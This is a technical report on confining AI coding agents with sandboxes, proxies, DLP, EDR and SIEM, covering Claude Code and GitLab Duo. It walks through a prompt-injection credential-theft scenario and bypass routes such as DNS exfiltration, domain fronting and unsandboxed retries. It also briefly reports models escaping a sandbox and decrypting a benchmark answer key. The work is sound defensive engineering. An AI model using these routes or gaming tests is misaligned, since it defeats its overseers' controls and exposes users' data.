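# Sandboxing AI agents to control their network traffic, together with proxies, endpoint detection and data-loss prevention

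## What each control sees and decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, editing files and calling web services. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a coding agent on a developer's laptop runs its tools with "the same permissions and entitlements as the user", so it can open any file the developer can open and connect to any server the developer can reach. A sandbox is an enforced boundary around a process that limits which files it can open, which system calls (requests to the operating system) it can make and which network destinations it can reach. Most organisations that sandbox an agent already run other security tools on the same machine or network, and the sandbox has to work alongside them.

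### One request and the controls in its path

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a software library. While looking up the documentation, the agent opens a web page where an outsider has planted instructions to find the file with the developer's cloud passwords and send it to a particular server. The language model receives the developer's request and the page's text together, and may follow instructions in either. An attack in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads is called prompt injection. The outsider's aim is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation.

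Developers train language models to resist attacks, with some success. Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, in one benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. McKerchar is less hopeful in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos. He cites a study in which human testers got past all 12 of the defences they tried, and he advises security teams to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to put their controls outside it.

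The first such control in the example is the sandbox. The agent has to read the password file before it can send it, and the operating system can refuse the read if the file is outside the folders the sandbox permits. This limit also applies to every program the agent starts. NVIDIA's security testers stress this because a check inside the agent's own software can't track a command after it launches another program. But passwords and access keys are often in the project folder, where the agent needs to work. The sandbox allows the agent to read those, so preventing it from sending them depends on the network controls.

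Egress is traffic that leaves a machine, sandbox or organisation. An egress proxy is a server that outgoing traffic must pass through, and it allows, refuses, changes or records each request. The simplest rule for it is an allowlist, a list of destinations that programs may reach, with everything else refused. The outsider's server is not on the list, so the proxy refuses the connection and the file stays where it is. McKerchar points out that a tight list prevents an agent from browsing or trying out new services, and that each new integration needs another entry.

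If the outsider has picked a destination on the list, the proxy has to check what the request contains. It usually cannot, because web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, and a proxy that merely passes an encrypted connection along can see only where it goes and how much data it carries. TLS inspection means decrypting web traffic at a proxy so that its content can be checked as well as its destination. The proxy answers the agent in place of the real server, using a certificate that the organisation has installed as trusted on its machines. It reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. McKerchar warns that this is costly and difficult, and that network controls tend to fail in ways that are hard to trace. Some programs also accept only a specific certificate and reject the proxy's.

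Data-loss prevention (DLP) needs decrypted traffic. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, citing the US standards institute NIST, defines DLP as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. In practice, these tools look for such data in files or traffic and block or report its transfer. McKerchar suggests borrowing the methods of programs that search source code for passwords left there by mistake. These programs compare text with known formats, such as the opening characters of a cloud provider's access keys. They also measure entropy, roughly how random a string of characters is, because generated keys look far more random than prose or code. Such a scanner would probably catch the password file if the agent sent it unchanged. If the agent compressed or encoded the file first, the known formats would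 disappear.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on the computer, outside the path of the request, that records process, file and network behaviour, raises alerts and can stop a process. In the example, it would record that the agent's process opened the password file and then made a connection. McKerchar argues that this is valuable because attackers have a finite set of techniques to use after a break-in, and that set stays the same when a model issues the commands. He also concedes that EDR "sees execution, not intent", so it would not flag an agent that deletes the wrong directory on a legitimate instruction.

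A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources, links related events and raises alerts. It could link the EDR's record of the file read to the proxy's record of the refused connection, so that an analyst who would have ignored either one alone sees both. It helps less when the transfer went through. Anthropic's engineers write that once an injected instruction has led an agent to send data along a permitted route, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

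| Control | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files, system calls and connections that the confined process and its child processes try to use | Access to files outside the permitted folders; connections by any route except the permitted one | The purpose of a permitted action; misuse of passwords and tools the agent needs for its work; programs outside the boundary |
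| Egress proxy with an allowlist | Destination, time and volume of each connection that reaches it | Requests to destinations not on the list | Encrypted content; the process behind a connection; traffic that takes another route; harmful use of an approved destination |
| TLS inspection with DLP | The decrypted request | Transfers of data in a form its rules recognise | Encoded or reworded data; connections that the proxy does not decrypt |
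| EDR | Processes, files and connections on a computer that runs its sensor | Known attack techniques, by stopping the process | The prompt and the reasoning behind an action; harmful actions that look ordinary; computers without a sensor and the inside of virtual machines |
| SIEM | Whatever logs the other controls send | Nothing directly; an alert can prompt a person or another tool to act | Events that no control logged; the meaning of a request that looks authorised |

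Security teams have long used "sandbox" to mean a malware sandbox, a disposable machine in which an analyst or an automatic mail filter opens a suspect file to find out what it does. The run lasts minutes and ends in a verdict, after which the machine returns to a clean state. Nobody needs the file to do useful work, so the analyst can cut or fake the network connection. An agent's sandbox runs a program that somebody wants to use, for hours or days, with real files and real connections, and it produces no verdict. Some advice on agents refers to the older kind of sandbox. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, for example, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner recommends testing agents in an environment isolated from production systems, and adds that ordinary network segmentation and firewall rules are enough to build one. Such a test can show how an agent behaves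 before its release, but it does nothing about the web pages the agent opens afterwards.

### Three sources of harm

The planted web page is an attack from outside, one of the three sources of harm that Anthropic's engineers list. The other two are misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the model.

User misuse includes malice and carelessness, such as asking the agent to get round a check the user finds annoying, or running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. The company does not expect better models to remove this risk, because more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better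 at getting round restrictions. External attack includes prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model, including the proxy.

The categories can overlap in a single event. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into the coding agent Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from outside, but the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's defences in the model assess an action largely by what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect. The engineers add that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. One prompt in one exercise is little evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. But whatever the rate,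 if the user appears to want the transfer, only a limit that applies regardless of what the user wants will stop it. Anthropic names two such limits, a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

Asking a person to approve each action, the obvious alternative, works only if that person notices the harmful ones. Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and the company found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. In the February exercise, the person at the keyboard had started the task in good faith and would presumably have approved it too.

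### An agent under an employee's account

Operating systems and most business software attribute actions to accounts. When a developer starts an agent, it acts under the developer's account, so the records show the developer's name even when the agent chose the command. A security team then has to work out separately whether an agent was involved and whether its actions were legitimate.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies the first on Windows computers. It defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out. Like a developer, such a program edits files, installs packages, runs tests and opens encrypted connections. It often runs inside a legitimate, signed program such as a code editor. Rules for catching malware are a poor fit because the agent is doing what its user asked,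 with its user's rights.

The paper splits what an observer can record about a program into two parts. Behaviour (β) includes the tree of processes and the number and timing of connections. Identity (ι) includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same β but different ι. An example is an agent script that polls a model and runs commands, paired with the same script polling a package index. A detector that uses only β must give both the same answer, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program.

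A test of how much this matters covered 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times on one workstation. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checks whether a process is talking to a known AI service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. But it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three, and where a provider shares its network addresses with other services, it could name the provider for only one to five minutes after the connection. According to the paper, the test is too small to rank detectors, and a richer behavioural rule, such as one that used the rhythm of a model's streamed replies, might separate some twins from agents.

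Canale and Soulis note that a network proxy cannot tell which process opened a connection, so it cannot distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script when both call the same AI provider.

On the second problem, whether an action is legitimate, McKerchar claims that an agent running an attacker's code looks the same to the endpoint as any other malicious process. That is true when the code uses a technique that EDR already treats as an attack, but EDR may not treat reading a file and sending it in an ordinary web request as one. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection system at the transport company Uber, argues that the missing evidence is the chain from the user's prompt through the model's reasoning to the action. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website, anyone who has the prompt can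 see the mismatch. Uber's sensor, installed on more than 7,200 machines, collects these chains from the logs that coding agents keep on the laptop. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, the system caught 67% of the attacks with no false alarms. The sensor runs once an hour, which is too late to stop a transfer, and Uber uses a separate check to block credential leaks.

An agent's own log is also incomplete. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for recording agents' system calls and network traffic, points out that the smallest unit in such a log is a single agent action. If the agent runs a helper script, the log does not show what the script did. System calls show this, but not what the user wanted. *AgentSight* (2025), another monitoring study, calls this separation the semantic gap between intent and action.

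A sandbox solves part of the first problem. If an organisation starts an agent inside a boundary with its own exit, any traffic leaving through that exit came from the agent or something it launched, so nobody has to infer its source from behaviour. This works only for agents that somebody has put in a sandbox, so an unapproved script on a developer's laptop is as hard to find as before.

### The confinement problem

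*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a version of the password-file problem. A customer runs somebody else's program, called the service, and has to give it confidential data. Known techniques could already keep the service from accessing the customer's other files, but two dangers remained. The service might do its job badly, in which case the customer could see the wrong results and complain. Or it might pass the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

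Lampson listed ways a service can leak data and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can also carry extra information. In Lampson's example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in it. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how busy the machine is in a pattern that another program can measure.

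Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would close all of these, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. His next rule allows calls only to programs that are trusted or themselves confined. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the caller, not the service, determines all input to them. Where masking takes too many resources, a customer who can accept some leakage may instead limit how much information a covert channel can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026) objects in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the amount leaked does not necessarily limit the harm when the communicating parties are strategic agents, since very little information may be enough to select a damaging outcome.

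A coding agent cannot work in total isolation. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agent code, lists the language model's servers, package registries and documentation sites as places the agent legitimately needs to contact. By Lampson's second rule, the company that hosts the model must then count as trusted, since it receives whatever text the agent gives the model. With masking, the organisation would fix the content of each permitted request. McKerchar describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate program makes the network call in a fixed form and the agent supplies only the parameters. The drawbacks, he notes, are that every integration needs a definition and the agent can no longer improvise. An allowlist is much less strict and lets the agent send whatever it likes to any address on the list.

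Lampson also observed that confinement constrains a particular run of a program and is not a property of the program itself. This suits agents, whose behaviour depends on what they read, because an operator can limit what an agent can reach without first establishing whether it is safe.

### The reference monitor

The other idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that the malicious user already had legitimate access and could write programs. The defence therefore had to be wherever the computer controls what a program may access. Anderson calls this defence a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt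 against a list of what the program's user is authorised to use. It must meet three requirements.

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

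Anderson's report applied these to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, which ran mostly with that check switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The report stated that the idea assumes the system knows who each user is and that communications between user and machine have their own protection.

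NIST's current catalogue of security controls still contains all three requirements almost word for word, in an entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. NIST's glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, so it also applies to an egress proxy.

On its own, a proxy fails the second requirement, that it always be invoked. On an ordinary laptop, using a proxy is often a setting, which a program can ignore by connecting directly. A sandbox can remove the direct route, as Claude Code's does by leaving a proxy as the only way out. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks agents' actions at the edge of an isolated environment. It argues that the monitor is always invoked because the isolation layer offers no other channel, whether the agent acts through a declared tool or a script it has just written.

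To be tamper-proof, the proxy and its rules must be outside the agent's reach. A rule in the agent's instructions does not meet this requirement because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues, the model receives it in the same input as the untrusted text it should control. A settings file that the agent can edit does not meet it either, so NVIDIA's testers want the operating system to block all writes to such files. Keeping the proxy small is harder. A list of permitted addresses is easy to check, but decryption and content rules add a lot of code. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

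### The claim to be tested

Lampson's and Anderson's ideas together suggest that a sandbox can make a proxy "always invoked" for one process and the programs it starts, and can label that process's traffic, but does not interpret the traffic. This claim can be tested against real systems.

In practice, an agent's traffic can bypass the proxy. NVIDIA's guidance mentions helper programs and startup commands that agents launch outside the sandbox, and nothing forces their traffic through the proxy. Data can also leave by another route, such as a DNS lookup that carries data in the name being looked up. McKerchar notes that on some products the sandbox is off by default.

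*Sandlock* gives a reason to expect that no boundary around a single process can tell data theft from legitimate work. Theft by prompt injection needs private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, all in one place, and a legitimate step of an agent's work often needs the same three. *Tether* (2026) tries to recover some of the meaning of what an agent does. It watches the system calls behind the agent's terminal commands and translates them into general actions such as reading, copying and sending over the network. An organisation can then attach rules to these actions, such as forbidding the agent to send anything after it has read the password file. But reading an ordinary project file and then sending data fits a backup as well as a theft, so another control, or a person, has to tell them apart. *Kairos* adds that a request to an outside party becomes irreversible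 as soon as it is sent, so the decision has to come while the proxy still holds the request.

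## Claude Code: one proxy as the only way out

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. Commands inside the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside it, according to the announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic open-sourced the underlying sandbox runtime, so other developers can inspect it and use it for their own agents. VS Code's *vscode-sandbox-runtime*, for example, adapts it for that editor.

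The sandbox is off by default, and it confines only the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes those commands start. The built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, add-on programs that give the agent more tools, also run outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that hiding a file from sandboxed commands does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and that the list of allowed domains does not limit the built-in web-fetching tool. To put everything behind one boundary, an organisation has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

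### The route to the proxy

Suppose the agent upgrading a software library runs `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages from a public registry. On Linux, Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a process a restricted view of the computer, and places it in a separate network namespace. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains that a namespace gives a process its own copy of the Linux network system, with its own interfaces, routing table and firewall rules. The command's copy has no connection to the real network, so if npm tries to contact the registry directly, Linux reports that the network is unreachable.

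Claude Code leaves one opening, a Unix domain socket, which is a channel between programs on the same machine.

1. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs where to find the proxy.
2. npm reads the variable and asks the proxy for a connection to the registry, giving the registry's hostname.
3. A small relay program, socat, carries the request through the socket and out of the sandbox.
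4. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
5. If the hostname is allowed, the proxy looks up its numeric address, checks that address and opens the connection.
6. npm and the registry set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.

On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandboxing framework. The command shares the machine's network, but by default Seatbelt blocks every connection except those to the proxy's port on the same machine. An attempt to connect directly fails with "Operation not permitted".

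The variables only help programs find the proxy. The operating system blocks the other routes, so the sandbox meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, at least for the commands inside it.

This setup breaks some legitimate tools. Most database drivers and plain `ssh`, the usual tool for logging in to remote machines, ignore the variables, so they fail even when their destination is allowed. Traffic that does not use TCP, the protocol beneath most web connections, cannot leave either. A developer who needs such a tool can exclude it from the sandbox, but it then runs with no file or network limits. If the excluded command is a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Developers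 who do this by excluding commands also make the sandbox less safe.

### Processes that the command starts

`npm install` can start many other programs, including the packages' own installation scripts. On Linux, a new process begins in its parent's namespace, and on macOS it inherits the Seatbelt restrictions. A malicious installation script can therefore reach the network only through the same proxy as npm, and nobody has to identify the script in advance.

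But a command can also act through a program that is already running outside the sandbox. For example, Docker runs software in containers, and its `docker` command sends instructions through a Unix socket to a background service with wide powers over the machine. Anthropic warns that opening this socket to sandboxed commands "effectively grants access to the host system".

On Linux, an optional system-call filter blocks access to Unix sockets, but the sandbox will start without it. The filter is particularly important on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, because WSL2 uses a Unix socket to launch Windows programs. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can launch them too. On macOS, applications can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Seatbelt blocks these by default because a command could use them to open another application outside the sandbox.

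### Looking up names

Before connecting to a named server, a program normally looks up the server's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). This lookup is itself outgoing traffic. Whoever controls a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it. A program can therefore put stolen data into a made-up name under an attacker's domain and look it up, which sends the data to the attacker even if no connection follows.

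A tool that filters web connections but allows DNS lookups leaves this route open. *httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental tool for confining coding agents that allows all DNS traffic by default and blocks everything else that is not a web request.

A command in Claude Code's sandbox cannot send a DNS lookup itself, because DNS normally uses UDP and the sandbox has no route out for UDP traffic. The proxy looks up the hostname instead, but only after the hostname passes the allowlist check. A made-up name under an unlisted domain fails that check, so no DNS query for it leaves the machine.

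An allowed hostname can still point to a dangerous address, because the domain's owner chooses which address it resolves to. On many cloud machines, programs can request details of the machine, sometimes including temporary access keys, from the address 169.254.169.254. The proxy refuses any hostname that resolves only to local addresses, such as this one or those of the developer's own machine. It still allows hostnames that resolve to ordinary addresses on a company's private network. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to.

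### Domains that are not on the list

The list of allowed domains starts empty. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), early versions of the runtime did not properly enforce the network limits when a policy left this list empty, a bug that version 0.0.16 fixed.

A command that requests an unlisted host stays in the sandbox and waits for a decision. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt with the hostname. Answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" also allows it in future sessions.

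In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews commands in the developer's place. Claude submits each command with a list of the extra hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews the two together. If it approves, the proxy opens those hosts for that command only. If the command tries to reach any other unlisted host, the proxy blocks the connection and reports the host's name, and Claude can resubmit the command with that host added. The proxy enforces the list exactly, but Claude proposes the list and the classifier approves it, so the choice of hosts is only as reliable as those two models. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) announced in August that auto mode was now Claude Code's default.

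Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts. In this mode, the proxy lets commands connect to unlisted hosts. A developer who turns off the prompts for a long unattended run, trusting the sandbox to contain the agent, therefore has no working allowlist. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode. The proxy always refuses domains on the separate deny list.

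When the proxy blocks a host, Claude sees which one and can ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer must approve this retry unless a standing rule allows the command. A rule that allows every use of `curl`, a common tool for web requests, would therefore let a blocked `curl` command run again outside the sandbox without the developer's approval. Users and administrators can turn the retry off.

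### Why the network limit needs file limits

A command that could write anywhere on the computer could get around the network limit. It might add a line to the terminal's startup file or replace a program the developer often uses. The altered file would later run outside the sandbox, with an ordinary network connection.

The sandbox therefore allows commands to write only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Even within these, it protects Claude Code's settings and its hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically outside the sandbox. A developer can remove this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether, not by adding a protected file to the list of writable paths. These rules help meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

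The default limits on reading are much looser. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (an earlier edition of the documentation), the files where developers keep cloud credentials and SSH keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to hide. Unless the developer or an administrator makes one, a malicious command can read the keys, and only the network controls prevent it from sending them out.

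### What the proxy does not check

By default, the proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program gives it. It does not decrypt TLS, so it cannot inspect what the program sends to an allowed host. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. Anyone can have an account there, and the proxy cannot distinguish the developer's repository from a stranger's by hostname alone.

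The hostname can also be misleading. Some hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, so a program can name an allowed site to the proxy and then ask the network for a different site inside the encrypted connection. This technique is called domain fronting. Docker, whose agent sandbox sends traffic through a similar proxy, warns of both problems.

An experimental setting makes Claude Code's proxy decrypt TLS traffic but adds no content filtering. Decryption lets the proxy inject credentials, so the command holds only a placeholder and the proxy adds the real password or key to the outgoing request.

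Anthropic has made more modest claims about sandboxing since the launch. In its 2025 announcement, it said that even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated, and cannot impact overall user security". In its current documentation, it says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". The newer description is more accurate because the proxy checks only hostnames.

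### Adding an organisation's own proxy

An organisation that wants to inspect the content of requests can either forward traffic from Claude Code's proxy to a corporate proxy or replace Claude Code's proxy with its own.

To keep using a corporate proxy, an administrator puts its address in the usual `HTTPS_PROXY` variable. Claude Code's proxy applies its allowlist and forwards allowed connections to the corporate proxy, so a request has to satisfy both. In this setup, the corporate proxy looks up the hostnames, and Claude Code skips its own check for local addresses.

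The organisation replaces it by running a proxy on the developer's machine and entering that proxy's port numbers in the sandbox settings. Normally, only the agent's commands connect to this proxy, so its log shows their traffic separately from the rest of the laptop's. But Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to that traffic, so the new proxy has to do all the filtering.

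Claude Code's proxy settings are easy to get wrong. It has separate ports for ordinary web traffic and for SOCKS, a more general proxy protocol, and a command can use either. If an administrator replaces only one of the proxies, Claude Code's domain lists still apply to the other but do not limit what a command reaches through the replacement. Claude Code also does not forward traffic from a replacement proxy to the corporate one, so the organisation has to set up that link itself. Unless a stricter policy is in force, a settings file in a downloaded repository can set the ports.

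To decrypt TLS, the organisation must also install its proxy's certificate inside the sandbox. On macOS, some common developer tools may reject the certificate because of Seatbelt's restrictions. Anthropic's `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting fixes this.

### Enforcing the sandbox across an organisation

Administrators can distribute managed settings, which override a developer's own. One of these settings determines what happens if the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing. By default, Claude Code fails open, running commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make it fail closed, so that it does not run.

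| Setting | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| `enabled: true` | The sandbox is off unless the developer turns it on | Claude's shell commands run in the sandbox |
| `failIfUnavailable: true` | Commands run unprotected if the sandbox cannot start | Claude Code exits at startup |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | Claude can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | Claude Code ignores the request |
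| `strictAllowlist: true` | The developer, a classifier or the permission mode decides about unlisted hosts | The proxy refuses them without asking |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly: true` | Developers can add domains to the list | Only the administrator's domains count, and the proxy refuses all others without asking |

Without the last setting, a developer can add domains to the administrator's list. Claude Code uses the administrator's value for an on-or-off choice, but it normally merges list entries from all sources.

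When an administrator turns off the unsandboxed retry, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Otherwise, a downloaded project could add its own exceptions.

Even then, developers can exclude commands from the sandbox through their personal settings, and Anthropic provides no setting that lets administrators prevent this. Commands that a developer types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox too. The sandbox does not work on native Windows, so a policy that fails closed prevents Claude Code from starting there. Windows users have to run Claude Code in WSL2 or a container.

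### Evidence from Anthropic's own use

Anthropic's figures on approvals and sandboxing come from its own usage data, staff and tests. It introduced the sandbox partly in response to approval fatigue, its term for people's declining attention to permission prompts. The 93% approval rate is ambiguous evidence of this, because a coding agent's requests are presumably mostly harmless and even a careful user would approve most of them. The share of harmful requests that people catch is a better measure.

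Hightower (2026), in a newsletter on AI engineering, reports such a measure from a later Anthropic study. Users approved 97% of prompts, and people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue, although Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default. An earlier Anthropic article reports that the classifier missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than its task allows, and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. The engineers recommend using the classifier inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

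In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. The announcement does not give the number of users, the period or the kinds of task, and Anthropic's engineers may work differently from its customers. More importantly, the figure does not show how often the sandbox prevents a theft, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It does show that people can work in the sandbox without constant prompts, which makes them more likely to leave it on.

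In the February 2026 exercise, a deceived employee pasted in a malicious prompt, and the resulting theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment can stop such an attack, because the instruction comes from the user.

Anthropic's article gives no results for the same prompt with those limits in place, so the conclusion rests on how the controls work. It also depends on the settings. With the sandbox on and its other settings at their defaults, a command can read the credentials file. When the command tries to connect to the outsider's server, manual mode prompts the employee for approval, but the employee already believes the task is legitimate. Auto mode sends the request to the classifier, which may have the same difficulty as the model's other defences.

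To make the limit independent of both, an administrator must set the proxy to refuse unlisted hosts without asking and turn off the unsandboxed retry. Blocking reads of the credentials file adds a second barrier. A permission rule that denies reading the file covers both the built-in Read tool and sandboxed commands, whereas the sandbox's read setting covers only the commands. None of these measures would help if the attacker persuaded the employee to type the command directly into Claude Code, where it would usually run outside the sandbox.

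## GitLab Duo: checking that the sandbox is on

GitLab, a platform where developers store code and run automated build and test jobs, uses the same Anthropic runtime to confine its own agents. GitLab calls an agent run on its Duo Agent Platform a flow, and a flow can run on a runner, a machine that carries out such jobs. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, the runner downloads a command-line program that connects to a GitLab service and carries out the file operations and Git commands the model chooses. GitLab wraps the whole flow in the runtime, whereas Claude Code's sandbox confines only shell commands. But by default the flow also continues if the sandbox cannot start, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log.

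### The rules for a flow's traffic

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* names four destinations that are always on the proxy's allowlist and that nobody can remove:

- `localhost`, the name a machine uses for itself
- `host.docker.internal`, the name a container uses for the machine that hosts it
- the domain of the organisation's GitLab server
- the Duo Workflow Service, which connects the flow to the model

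A flow needs the last two to work, but data could also leave the sandbox through the GitLab domain, because GitLab.com hosts other people's projects too. Claude Code can have the same problem with github.com. The user's GitLab token also stays available inside the sandbox, because the flow needs it for Git operations.

On GitLab.com, the owner of a top-level group, which contains an organisation's projects, sets the baseline rules. On a self-managed server, an administrator sets them. Each project can add rules in `agent-config.yml`, and a checkbox in the group or server settings determines how the two sets combine.

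| Project setting | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Extra allowed domains | Added to the baseline | Ignored |
| Extra denied domains | Added to the baseline | Added to the baseline |
| GitLab's recommended domains | The project's choice overrides the baseline | The project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets | The project's choice overrides the baseline | The project can only turn it off |

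If a domain is on both the allowed and denied lists, the proxy blocks it. The four fixed destinations are an exception, because the proxy lets them through before it checks the denied list.

The recommended list has more than 100 entries, mostly package registries, code hosts and cloud services. It is off by default, and GitLab warns that data could leave through it. One entry covers every storage bucket on Amazon's S3 service, where anyone can rent space. In flexible mode, a project can turn the whole list on even if the administrator left it off.

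### Runs without the sandbox

The sandbox applies only if the container image (the packaged software in which the flow runs) includes the runtime, the session runs on a runner, and the job can create user and mount namespaces, which are Linux features that give a process its own view of accounts and files.

Ordinary configuration choices can break these conditions. A project that replaces GitLab's default image with a standard Python one loses the sandbox unless somebody installs the runtime and its dependencies. Some administrators harden Linux machines by setting the permitted number of user namespaces to zero. The sandbox cannot start on a runner with that setting, even if the job has privileged access.

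When the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) can't create the sandbox, the job log contains a line such as "Warning: SRT found but can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges), running command directly". From that point no domain rule applies, not even the administrator's, and the flow can contact anything the runner can reach. The flow may still finish its task normally, so a successful run doesn't show that the sandbox was on. GitLab's *AI Governance* describes streaming records of agent sessions to a SIEM, including the prompt, tools, model and project, but doesn't mention the state of the sandbox. A security team that relies on those records may have to search the job logs for the warning.

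GitLab fails open so that flows keep working when the sandbox is unavailable. Another control in the same product fails closed. If GitLab cannot look up which tools an agent may use, the agent gets no tools, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. Failing open can also affect much less than a whole run. Cloudflare's *Package registry security* describes a proxy feature that recognises software downloads by their web address and treats any request it cannot classify as ordinary traffic. That request escapes the package rules, whereas a GitLab flow that falls back loses all of the sandbox's network and file limits.

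Flows can still be interrupted despite the fallback. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an incident on 3 June in which flows failed because the sandbox was on. The agent connects to GitLab over WebSocket, a protocol for long-lived connections, which the sandbox's proxy does not support. A configuration change had left those connections going through the proxy, so GitLab reverted the change.

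GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, the job fails if the runtime is missing or cannot create the sandbox. The setting covers every project in the group or on the server, and a project cannot turn it off in its configuration file.

However, the check only looks for a command named `srt` inside the job. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so a program that isolates nothing could pass. GitLab therefore says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for those projects. In those cases, the check does not meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

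### Commands that run first

A project can list commands in `setup_script`, for example to install software that a flow needs. The runner executes these commands before the sandbox applies, with an ordinary network connection. GitLab warns that they can also read sensitive variables, including the access token of the user who triggered the flow. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect which commands run with other people's credentials.

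According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a change has no effect until someone merges it there. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the file.

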